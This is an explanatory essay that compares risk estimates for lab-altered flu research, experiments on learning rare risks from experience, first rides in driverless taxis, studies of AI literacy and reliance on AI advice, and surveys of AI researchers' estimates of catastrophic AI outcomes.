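Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, who worked at a centre for health security, supported the funding pause in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), which included an illustrative calculation. They began with American accident reports, as Louis Ullian had begun with failed rockets. The reports listed four infections over 2,044 laboratory-years at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, a rate of about 0.2% per laboratory per year.

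They then estimated the chance that an infected worker would start an outbreak that nobody could contain. One simulation gave 10–20%, and simpler models gave 5% to 60%. Multiplying this range by 0.2% gives a risk of 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000 for each year that one laboratory does the work. They treated uncontrolled spread as a pandemic, because nobody has ever stopped an easily transmissible flu strain once it was widespread.

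Past flu pandemics infected 24–38% of the world's population. If a new one infected the same share and killed 1–60% of those infected, roughly 17 million to 1.6 billion people would die. Lipsitch and Inglesby's article gives 2 million to 1.4 billion, but the lower figure does not follow from its inputs. Allowing for the small chance of a pandemic, they estimated an average of between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

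Fouchier answered with a calculation for his own laboratory, which ten people had access to. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he concluded that an infection there would spread to someone else far less than once in 33 billion years, and he called the risk negligible.

| Chance per laboratory-year | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| A worker catches the virus | 1 in 500 | Below 1 in 1 million |
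| The infection then spreads | 5% to 60% | Below 2.5 to 30 in a million |
| Both happen | 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion |

Fouchier reduced the 5–60% range for uncontrolled spread but gave no separate probability for a pandemic. He thought a pandemic on the scale of the other calculation was unrealistic because he had adapted his viruses to ferrets, not people.

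### Where the factor of 40 million comes from

The two results differ by a factor of about 40 million, which is a factor of about 2,000 from infection multiplied by 20,000 from spread. Eight changes to the inputs produce the whole difference.

| Fouchier's change | Divides the risk by | Support for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Count only infections with viruses, of which there were none, as "fewer than one" instead of four | 4 | US accident reports |
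| Count 10 workers instead of the average of 34 people with access | 3.4 | US accident reports |
| Allow for sealed cabinets, training and other precautions | 10 | His assumption |
| Allow for vaccination | 3 | Studies of ordinary flu vaccines |
| Allow for antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | Studies of flu patients and their contacts |
| Assume that treated, vaccinated workers give off less virus | 100 | His assumption, drawing on flu studies |
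| Quarantine exposed workers | 100 | Hospital policy and an estimate of normal social contacts |
| Assume that the altered virus spreads less well | 2 | Ferret experiments and his judgement |

The accident reports support lowering the risk estimate by a factor of about 14. The three largest round numbers, 10, 100 and 100, together lower it by a factor of 100,000, and nobody had measured any of them in a laboratory like his.

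In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby disputed nearly every line. They knew of no evidence that virus laboratories have fewer accidents than bacteria laboratories. They also pointed out that observing no infections in 2,044 years of laboratory work does not show that the true rate is below 1 in 2,044 a year. By a standard statistical rule, the rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 2,044, or about 0.15% a year, only slightly below their original 0.2%.

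Counting workers instead of laboratories can also mislead, because people with permission to enter a laboratory may rarely do so. The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases recorded three infections in 634,500 hours of actual work in its own laboratories. That is about 1 per 100 full-time workers per year, roughly 700 times the 1 in 70,000 that Fouchier started from.

They also accused him of counting vaccines and drugs twice, since many of the workers in the accident reports already had that protection. They thought drugs and vaccines together probably make an infected person five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times.

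Quarantine works only if somebody notices the exposure. Rozell (2015), in *Assessing and managing the risks of potential pandemic pathogen research*, mentions an estimate that 5–15% of escapes would go undetected. If even 5% of infections in Fouchier's laboratory went unnoticed, and those spread as easily as his critics supposed, his final figure would be about 1,000 times too low. The risk would be at most about 1 in 33 million per laboratory-year, still far below his critics' estimate. Most of the remaining disagreement is about how often workers catch the virus.

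Multiplying the safeguards together, as Fouchier did, also assumes that they fail independently. If nobody notices an exposure, neither the drugs nor the quarantine can help. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2014, staff sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they mistakenly believed it was harmless, so the laboratory's precautions could not protect the people who received it. John Holdren's argument about reactors applies here too, because the chance that at least one of the eight inputs is wrong is much greater than one in 33 billion.

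Lipsitch and Inglesby also relied on weak inputs. Their 5–60% estimate came from models, and their 0.2% figure came from data on laboratories that mostly did different work. In their first article, they had listed five reasons their figures might be too high, including better containment and the possibility that a virus that spreads between ferrets would not spread between people. They agreed that Fouchier's precautions deserved some credit, but left impartial assessors to decide how much.

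### Klotz's calculation and Fouchier's concessions

Lynn Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time for Escape*, argued that Fouchier's figure for infections was too low, but also calculated the risk for the whole field if it were right. If each laboratory has a one in a million chance of an infection per year, 30 laboratories working for ten years have a 0.03% chance of at least one. Klotz assumed a 10% chance that this would start a pandemic and 140 million deaths if it did, which gives an expected toll of 4,200. If the annual chance per laboratory were instead 0.2%, the rate drawn from accident reports, the chance of at least one infection would be 45%.

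Fouchier replied that little more than a handful of laboratories did such work, and that Klotz had ignored his much lower figure for spread. Using the highest version of that figure in the same calculation reduces the expected toll from 4,200 deaths to about one. So the assumptions about drugs and quarantine greatly affect the estimate, even if infections are very rare.

In the same letter, *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"*, Fouchier (2015) conceded three points to Lipsitch and Inglesby. His factor of 10 for extra precautions was an assumption that needed further analysis, vaccines were not available for every strain, and biosafety measures could not stop someone from stealing a virus. He did not publish a new total. Removing the factor of 10 would still leave an estimate of one escape in more than 3 billion years, so this concession did little to weaken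 his argument.

Fouchier knew his laboratory better than his critics did, and some of his reductions reflect real precautions that national accident reports cannot capture. He also had the most to lose. He declared funding from the European Union and an American institute for his research on transmission, and declared that he was an inventor on a related patent. His critics had no such stake, but they were not neutral either. Earlier in 2014, Lipsitch and Galvani had argued in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* that such research would pose substantial risks to human life.

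Fouchier's description of the virus had also changed, from one that made the research sound important to one that made it sound safe. In 2011 he called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", but by 2015 he was arguing that it would probably spread poorly among people. Lipsitch and Inglesby saw no new data that would explain the shift. They added that if little can be learned about people from ferret experiments, the experiments are also less useful for predicting pandemics. Fouchier had anticipated this objection in his original calculation, arguing that researchers can still learn basic biology from animal experiments when the results do not transfer directly to humans.

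Later evidence has not settled the numbers. The US government commissioned an independent assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which mainly compared altered strains with natural ones, partly because so little was known about how often laboratory workers make mistakes. Stuart Blacksell and colleagues found published reports of 309 infections, eight of them fatal, and 16 escapes in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (2024). Those reports cover many microbes and kinds of laboratory, and nobody can turn them into a rate without the total number of laboratory-years.

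After ordering a pause in 2025, the US government announced in July 2026 that it would end federal support for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, work that gives microbes hazardous new abilities. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports objections from microbiologists. In August, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the guidelines that grew out of Asilomar.

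## Experiments on direct experience: rare accidents, self-driving cars and chatbots

The dispute over altered flu can't show whether working with a hazard makes people discount it, because nobody can randomly assign biologists to spend ten years handling dangerous viruses. Psychologists have run a small version of that experiment with gambles for money. They tell one group the odds and let another group discover them by trying the gamble. The two groups often choose differently, mostly because people who try a gamble a few times seldom see its rare outcomes.

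### Learning odds by reading and by trying

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) begins with disagreements between doctors and patients. Parents who looked up a childhood vaccine on a US government website would read that up to 1 child in 1,000 develops a high fever and about 1 in 14,000 has a seizure. Doctors have the same figures, but they also remember many vaccinated children, nearly all of whom were fine. If people give a rare event less weight when they learn about it from experience, doctors and parents could disagree about the vaccine even though they accept the same statistics.

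To test this, the researchers recruited 100 students at the Technion in Haifa, Israel. Half read descriptions of gambles, such as a choice between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. The other half saw two buttons on a screen and weren't told the odds. Each press showed one outcome drawn from that button's gamble. Students could press as often as they liked for free, then chose one button for a draw that counted, at 2 cents a point. There were six pairs of gambles, and 25 students in each group faced each pair.

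| Option with the rare outcome | Alternative | Chose it after reading the odds | Chose it after trying the buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 (rarely, nothing) | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 for certain | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 (rarely, nothing) | Lose 3 for certain | 72% | 44% |
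| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The groups differed by 36 percentage points on average. The gamble most like a dangerous technology had a 10% chance of losing 32, and people who had tried the buttons were twice as likely to take it. When the rare outcome was a large win, trying the buttons made the gamble less attractive. In both cases, people who had tried the buttons chose as if the rare outcome mattered less, not as if they had become more optimistic in general.

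Students pressed the buttons a median of only 15 times per pair, or about seven times per button. Of the 25 students offered a 10% chance of winning 32, 18 never saw the win. When the gamble carried a rare loss, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than the odds implied took the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected. Recent draws also counted for more, with the second half of a student's draws predicting 75% of final choices and the first half 59%.

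Students who read the odds didn't choose well either. They picked the option with the better average payoff 51% of the time, compared with 41% for those who used the buttons. According to prospect theory, a leading account of how people choose between gambles, people who read about a small probability tend to give it too much weight. So if an analyst who reads accident reports disagrees with an operator who has never had an accident, the analyst may be giving the risk too much weight and the operator too little.

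The students in the experiment made choices but were not asked to estimate probabilities. Hertwig and colleagues point out that someone could state the odds correctly and still choose as if the rare event hardly mattered. They also counted any event with a probability of 20% or less as rare, a threshold far above the probability of a reactor accident.

### The size of the gap and the role of small samples

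Researchers disagreed about what the result meant. Barron and Ursino's *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (2013) recounts that Hertwig's team wanted a new theory for choices based on experience, while Fox and Hadar suggested in 2006 that sampling error alone was the cause. People who draw a small sample usually see a rare event less often than its true probability would predict, so they may be responding sensibly to what they saw.

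Suppose 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble in which one outcome has a 10% chance. They should see that outcome twice on average. About 285 people will see it exactly twice, 323 will see it more often, and 392 will see it once or never. The group's average is correct, but more people will underestimate the risk than overestimate it.

Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, combined 80 data sets with more than 6,000 participants and 70,000 choices. The average description-experience gap was 9.7 percentage points on the measure closest to the original one, and 13.4 on a measure that compared people's choices with the predictions of prospect theory. Both are much smaller than the 36-point gap reported in 2004.

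The gap was about 20 points when one option was risky and the other certain, but on the first measure it almost disappeared when both were risky. When only one option was risky, the gap also grew as the rare outcome became rarer. Deciding whether to use a hazardous technology at all resembles a choice between a risky option and a certain one.

Small samples were the largest cause of the gap. The median number of draws was 20, and in 36% of cases the person never saw at least one of the possible outcomes. When researchers reduced or removed sampling error, for instance by making people draw 100 times or by telling one person exactly what another had seen, the gap still averaged 14.8 points, with results ranging from 3.5 to 26.1. Subtracting 14.8 from 20 would not give the share due to small samples, because the experiments used different gambles and some methods changed how people searched.

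Wulff and colleagues also looked at cases in their data where a person had happened to see an outcome about as often as its true probability implied. They had enough of these cases to study six gambles, and the gap appeared in five. Fox and Hadar's explanation therefore accounts for much of the effect but not all of it. An operator who has personally seen an accurate sample of accidents may still give them less weight than someone who reads the same record.

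### What 500 accident-free uses show

Real disasters are usually much rarer than 10%, so personal experience is an even poorer guide to them. If each use of a machine independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in disaster, the chance of 500 safe uses in a row is 0.999^500, or about 61%.

If a machine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster per use and 1,000 people each use it 500 times, about 606 will see no disaster, 303 will see one and 90 will see more than one. Anyone who judges by personal experience alone will conclude that the risk is either zero or at least 1 in 500. No one's experience can match the true rate, because 500 uses produce half a disaster on average.

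Surveys of experienced users may also miss people who saw a disaster, because some will have stopped using the machine and others may have died. This selection effect would make experienced users look more confident than the whole group's record justifies, even if none of them reasoned badly.

Still, 500 safe uses do rule out some risks. If the risk per use is *p*, the chance of 500 safe uses in a row is (1 − *p*)^500. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.6%, or 1 in 167, and lower for any higher risk, so statisticians call 0.6% the upper bound at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of safe uses gives approximately the same bound, a shortcut Lipsitch and Inglesby used for laboratory infections.

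| Safe uses in a row | Chance of such a run if the risk is 1 in 1,000 | Upper bound on the risk per use |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 3% |
| 500 | 61% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.03% |

If the true risk is 1 in 1,000 per use, the 95% upper confidence bound after 500 safe uses is still six times too high. Ruling out a risk of 1 in 1,000 at that confidence level takes about 3,000 safe uses. The Shuttle's 24 safe flights before *Challenger*, during which its teams came to accept damaged seals, ruled out only risks above about 12% per flight. NASA would have needed about 300,000 safe flights to support its estimate of 1 in 100,000.

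Practice should nevertheless make people slightly more optimistic. Suppose an operator thinks a machine's accident risk per use is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. The chance of 500 safe uses in a row is 61% with the riskier machine and 99.5% with the safer one. After such a run, the operator should lower the probability of having the riskier machine from 50% to 38%. Lowering it to 5% would be reasonable only after almost 3,000 safe uses. So people who become more relaxed after working with a machine may be right to relax, even if they do so by the wrong amount.

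All of these calculations assume that the risk stays the same. That is a fair assumption for a machine that doesn't change, but developers keep replacing AI systems with more capable ones. Suppose someone has used five versions of a system 100 times each without trouble. The newest version may behave differently from the others, so only the last 100 uses are direct evidence about it, and they are compatible with a risk of up to 3% per use.

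Earlier versions may also have been harmless because they weren't capable of much. A program that can't write working code will never break into a bank's computers, however it would behave if it could. Its clean record is good evidence that it lacks the ability, but poor evidence about a successor that has it. The problem is worse for existential risk, because nobody can live through human extinction and learn from it, so people's experience will never include an extinction, however high the risk was.

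### First rides in driverless cars

Researchers can use driverless taxis to measure people's opinions just before and just after their first direct experience of a technology. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, reports that more than nine in ten US adults have never ridden in one, so most opinions about driverless cars must come from description.

In late 2023, Wang, Hu and colleagues took 30 people aged 18 to 36 on their first ride in a commercial driverless taxi in Guangzhou, China (*An Exploration of Users' Trust in and Willingness to Pay*, 2024). Each person rode about 15 kilometres through the city in around 40 minutes, with two experimenters in the car and nobody at the wheel. Before and after the ride, participants answered questions such as whether they felt safe, whether the car was safer than a human driver and whether they would take it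 in bad weather.

Average trust rose by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 1.13). The researchers also asked how willing people were to use driverless taxis instead of ordinary ones, including at a higher price. That score rose by 0.69 points among the 20 men, but the researchers found no increase among the 10 women. Trust and willingness to use can therefore change separately, though ten women are too few to show that the ride had no effect on them.

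All 30 rides went smoothly, but that would be likely even if the taxis were quite dangerous. If they crashed on 1 ride in 100, there would still be a 74% chance of 30 rides without a crash. The rides therefore provided almost no information about serious crashes. They did show how the car handled ordinary driving, such as whether it braked smoothly and coped with traffic, so someone who had expected it to struggle had good reason to trust it more afterwards.

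Passengers also respond to things that have little to do with crash rates. Peixuan Xiong, Dengbo He and colleagues (2025) had 30 people think aloud during their first driverless ride, and found that cautious driving and a display that makes the car's actions clear can increase trust. Cautious driving may well prevent crashes, but a clearer display could make passengers feel safer without making the car safer.

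Other ride studies used cars with less automation. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions, but a person must take over when it signals. *What drives people to accept automated vehicles?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), a field study of a Level 3 car, found that the ride increased people's trust in self-driving vehicles and made the vehicles seem more useful and easier to use. After the ride, but not before it, people's views of how easy the vehicles would be to use predicted whether they intended to use them.

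These results are weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. Wang and colleagues gave everyone the same ride, so they had no comparison group that spent 40 minutes in an ordinary taxi. People who answer the same questions twice in an hour, with the researchers sitting beside them, may guess which answer the researchers hope for. A control group would help measure that effect. The study also had no follow-up, so it can't show how long the extra trust lasted.

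Researchers have also mostly studied what happens when nothing goes wrong. *The effect of ride experience on changing opinions toward autonomous vehicle safety* (2021), for example, examined how opinions changed after a successful ride. If a car is dangerous, a few passengers will have a crash and probably lose a lot of trust, while the rest will gain a little. A study of 30 passengers is likely to include only people who didn't crash.

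The Guangzhou study did not ask participants to estimate the chance of a crash. *Passengers' acceptance and perceptions of risk while riding in an automated vehicle* came closer to measuring risk estimates by asking people how risky turning, accelerating and braking were during a ten-minute trip. But these are all things a passenger can watch the car do. Someone could be comfortable with them and still believe that the car's software has a rare, deadly fault, or that more advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

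### AI literacy, chatbots and fear

Researchers could test how chatbots affect people's views of risk by assigning some people to use one for several months, keeping others away from it, and comparing how the two groups' risk estimates change. Recent research on the public has instead measured what people already know about AI and how readily they use it. This makes it hard to tell whether experience with AI changes people's views of risk or whether the people who choose to use it already saw the risks differently.

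Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found in most of their seven studies that people who knew less about AI wanted to use it more. In four polls, most people predicted the opposite. The researchers measured AI literacy, meaning factual knowledge of AI, with multiple-choice tests. Among 234 undergraduates, lower scorers were more willing to use a chatbot for written assignments. Among 1,006 Americans chosen to be representative of the country, lower scorers were more inclined to have an AI system, rather than a person, do tasks such as writing a funny story or planning a business.

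In the study most relevant to risk, 1,000 people answered 17 questions about AI. The study then measured several of their attitudes on seven-point scales, including openness to AI products (such as whether they make life easier and have more benefits than drawbacks) and fear that AI will turn against humans or make them obsolete. The table uses the study's results to show the average difference in these attitudes between people who got five more questions right and people who got five fewer.

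| Attitude | Difference for five more correct answers |
|---|---|
| Openness to AI products | −0.20 |
| Seeing AI as magical | −0.65 |
| Feeling awe at AI | −0.70 |
| Belief that AI is capable | +0.35 |
| Fear of AI's impact on humanity | −0.45 |

People who knew less about AI were more open to using it, even though they feared it more and thought it less capable. Tully and colleagues explain this by awe. Someone who doesn't know how a program can write a love poem may find it magical that it can, and so want to use it. Consistent with this, the pattern reversed for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, where people who knew more about AI were more open to using it.

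A company that measured only openness would wrongly conclude that people who knew less about AI were less worried about it. People who knew more were less afraid, which also goes against the belief that study brings pessimism. But the test covered general knowledge of AI, which has little bearing on the arguments about catastrophe that Herd had in mind, so it isn't a good measure of hazard knowledge. The fear scale doesn't measure probability either.

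In a study of 401 people, lower AI literacy was linked to more frequent use of AI tools, even after the researchers controlled for general knowledge, gender, desire for independence and readiness to adopt new technology. The link could still have other causes, because the researchers never assigned anyone to learn about AI.

That study asked how often people had used five kinds of tool in the previous six months. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) analysed the answers for each kind separately. Most people had never used four of the five: image generators, productivity tools, website design services and health apps. People with higher literacy were clearly less likely to have tried these four. The predicted chance of never having used a given tool rose from 50% at very low literacy to 82% at very high literacy.

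For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the same change raised it only from 27% to 35%, a difference that chance could easily explain. When Inouzhe Valdes used the original study's control variables instead, people with higher literacy used writing assistants significantly less often, though they were not significantly less likely to have tried them. So it is unclear whether people who know more about AI use chatbots less. The undergraduates' answers don't settle this, because they said what they would do with a free chatbot, not what they had done.

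In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how much people rely on an AI system's advice. They asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After each answer, most participants received a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly chose whether each suggestion was right or wrong.

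The researchers also scored each person's background in AI, based on their knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the lowest scores had a 20% chance of changing their answer after seeing the AI system's suggestion. The chance rose to 25% for people with somewhat higher scores and fell to 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that people with a little background are prone to rely on AI too much, because they know enough to feel confident but not enough to recognise its limits.

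This curve resembles the LessWrong participant's guess that people with moderate knowledge of deep learning worry less than those who know a little or a lot. But the experiment measured reliance on advice about aircraft, and someone can take that advice while worrying about AI in general. The percentages also don't show who relied on the system wisely, since changing an answer was a mistake whenever the advice was wrong.

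The researchers randomised the advice but not people's backgrounds, so someone who became interested in AI because they already trusted it would raise the middle of the curve without having learned anything. Most people at the top of the scale were also not specialists, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions completely correctly. A sample of the general public contains too few people who build AI or study its dangers to show how much such people rely on it, let alone how likely they think a catastrophe is.

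## Surveys of AI researchers and AI safety specialists

Several teams have surveyed people who publish AI papers. When one team asked for probabilities, the typical researcher gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. When another team asked what worried researchers most about AI, only about 3% named existential risk. These results are compatible, because someone can give a catastrophe a 5% chance and still worry more about something else.

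### The AI Impacts survey

The probabilities come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its best-known figures are from the October 2023 survey, which 2,778 people took. Grace, Stewart and colleagues released them in a 2024 preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a journal version in October 2025. AI Impacts still described the 2024 results as "coming soon" at the end of that month, so the published answers show what researchers thought less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT.

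The team wrote to everyone it could find who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, offering each person $50 or an equivalent donation to charity. About 18,500 of the addresses worked, and 15% of the people contacted responded.

The team asked all respondents to assume that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it called high-level machine intelligence. Respondents then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. Some 58% of respondents gave it at least 5%, 38% at least 10%, and one in ten at least 25%.

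About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but almost half of that group gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Nearly two-thirds of all respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

The median for the worst outcome was also 5% in 2016 and 2022. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers as a group came to expect powerful AI sooner but did not think it more dangerous. Their combined forecast in 2023 gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, instead of 2060 as in the 2022 forecast, while the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%.

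### How the wording changed the answers

The team also asked about extinction directly, randomly giving each person one of three versions of the question. All three concerned "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Grace and colleagues reported these results for 2023:

| What would cause the catastrophe | People | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
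|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophe from loss of control cannot be more probable than a catastrophe from AI advances in general. Yet people asked about loss of control gave higher probabilities than people asked the general question, by about three percentage points on average. Random assignment alone would produce a difference that large less than one time in a hundred. The 2022 survey found a similar difference.

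Psychologists call this kind of mistake the conjunction fallacy. Adding detail to a story makes it less likely to be true but can make it easier to believe. The phrase "inability to control" may have brought a particular story to mind, much as an engineer's list of improbable leaks could make a nuclear waste store seem more dangerous.

The format of the question seems to have mattered even more. The mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 9%, compared with 14% to 19% for the three extinction questions, although nearly everyone answered one question of each type. The "extremely bad" figure should be at least as high, because that category includes extinction, permanent disempowerment and any other disaster on that scale. It may have been lower because people had to divide 100% among five outcomes in the first question, but entered only one number for an extinction question.

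Other wordings might have changed the answers much more. Grace and colleagues mention an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Some first saw the odds of other rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the ordinary way.

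AI Impacts doubts that its respondents wrote 5% when they meant something tiny, because someone who thought the chance was one in a million and felt obliged to write a whole number would write 0 or 1. This is a good argument against the idea that people rounded up, but it doesn't show what AI researchers would have said after reading about lightning. AI Impacts also says it knows of only one experiment that has found so large an effect.

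Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that such questions promote the idea of an existential threat by asking about it. The survey also covered everyday problems such as misinformation, which half of the respondents rated before they read anything about extinction. The term "disempowerment" is also broad. Some respondents wrote in outcomes other than extinction, and AI Impacts acknowledges that it can't tell how much of the 5% is for extinction itself.

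### Who answered

The response rate was 15%, so the results could mislead if worried researchers were more likely to take part. Even a fairly small difference could put the median among everyone invited below 5%. This would happen if researchers who give the worst outcome at least a 5% chance were 1.4 times as likely to respond as the rest, for example at rates of 17.5% and 12.5%. Almost half of the researchers invited would still give the worst outcome at least a 5% chance.

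The team tried to prevent this by describing the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress". Someone who recognised the organisers or followed the links could still guess that the survey would ask about risk. But about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction.

Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 people who responded and 589 who did not. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. These differences probably did not change the median much, because the median was the same for researchers in industry and in universities, and women made up only about a tenth of both respondents and non-respondents.

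Some people do decline the survey because of their opinions. In 2024 the team asked non-respondents why they had declined, and 12 answered. Two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from the survey, such as support for slowing AI down or a shift of attention from present risks to long-term ones. Twelve people are too few to show how common this is.

The best evidence against a large bias comes from respondents who had hardly thought about the subject. Their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%, and they are unlikely to have joined the survey to promote an answer, so campaigners did not produce the 5% figure. A milder bias, in which slightly worried people were slightly more willing to respond, is harder to rule out.

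### Thinking about AI and working on it

The team asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. According to a table in both versions of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 34% of those who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the subject gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10%, compared with 71% of those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal". This would strongly support Herd's claim that serious thought makes people more pessimistic.

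However, the table can't be right. There were 621 people who had thought little about the subject and 1,113 who had thought a lot, so the percentages imply that about 1,000 of them gave more than 10%. But only about 1,030 of all 2,704 people who answered the question gave 10% or more. That would leave about 30 of the 970 or so who had thought a moderate amount about it, or 3%, when we would expect between 34% and 71%.

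The same appendix gives both groups a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome, which is impossible if 71% of one group gave more than 10%. The table's percentages for extremely good outcomes also conflict with the medians. The journal version repeats the table without a correction, so the 34% and 71% figures are too unreliable to use until the team explains them.

The medians fit the survey's overall results much better:

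| Outcome | Had thought little | Had thought a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 9% |
| Extremely good | 10% | 15% |

People who had thought more about the subject gave a somewhat higher probability of extinction or disempowerment, but also a higher probability of an extremely good outcome. This looks more like a belief that advanced AI will change a great deal, for better or worse, than like pessimism.

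Grace and colleagues warn that even a real difference between the groups would be hard to interpret. Thinking about a topic presumably improves people's predictions, but people may also think about AI a lot because it already worries them, which is the selection effect in Trammell's example.

The median of 9% is also lower than Herd would predict, since he expected serious thinkers to end up far above 10%. He could reply that the group had not thought seriously enough. To count as having thought "a lot", a respondent only needed to have formed a personal view, and only about 10% of respondents said the subject had been a particular interest.

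Years of work in AI are a better measure of practice than of study. Grace and colleagues found that time in the field had no significant effect on forecasts, but this result concerned when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. They reported risk separately, as the share of people who gave an extremely bad outcome at least 5%:

| Group | Gave at least 5% |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 57.8% |
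| At least 5 years in current field | 54.4% |
| At least 10 years | 51.4% |
| At least 20 years | 48.0% |
| At least 100 citations | 62.3% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59.0% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56.3% |

The share is almost ten points lower among respondents with 20 years in their field than among all respondents, as we would expect if practice made people more optimistic. But the table doesn't give the size of each group, so chance could explain some of the difference. People who began 20 years ago also entered a very different field and may have been less worried from the start. Researchers with at least 100 citations, who have presumably done more work than average, were slightly more worried than respondents as a whole. The team concluded that seniority made little difference.

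Researchers in industry and universities gave similar estimates. Both groups had medians of 5% for an extremely bad outcome and 5% for extinction or disempowerment. Industry researchers were a little more hopeful, with a median of 12.75% for an extremely good outcome, compared with 10% for university researchers. "Industry" includes many companies that are not frontier labs, so these figures can't show what people at frontier labs think.

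### What worries researchers most

The other large survey came from University College London (UCL). In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how much they differ. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had written AI-related papers, and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. One question was open-ended: "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

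The researchers sorted 3,718 written answers into categories by hand, putting some in two or three. The table shows the four most common worries, followed by all the categories that might include concern about existential risk.

| Greatest worry | Share |
|---|---|
| Malicious use by criminals or others | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Loss of jobs | 7.1% |
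| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Superintelligent or sentient systems | 2.0% |
| Unspecified fears about safety | 1.6% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |

The much-quoted 3% depends partly on how the team categorized the answers. The team counted one answer about making high-stakes decisions with AI "without knowing that is aligned with our interests" under alignment, but someone else might have counted it as existential risk. The last five rows add up to 12%, or less if some answers appear in more than one row. That is an upper limit for existential risk, since many of these answers may have had nothing to do with extinction. Combining categories would also raise the total for other worries, and almost a quarter of the answers mentioned some kind of misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

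On any of these counts, a small minority name existential risk as their greatest worry, but this doesn't show how likely researchers think it is. If 100 researchers all thought there was a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction and were certain that it would spread misinformation, all of them could name misinformation as their greatest worry. Someone else who thought the chance was only 1% might still name extinction, because it would be so much worse than anything else.

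The 2023 AI Impacts survey shows the same pattern within a single sample of researchers. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 people to rate how much concern 11 possible problems deserved over the next 30 years. False information, such as deepfakes, ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked seventh. Yet researchers gave median probabilities of 5% or 10% for extinction or disempowerment.

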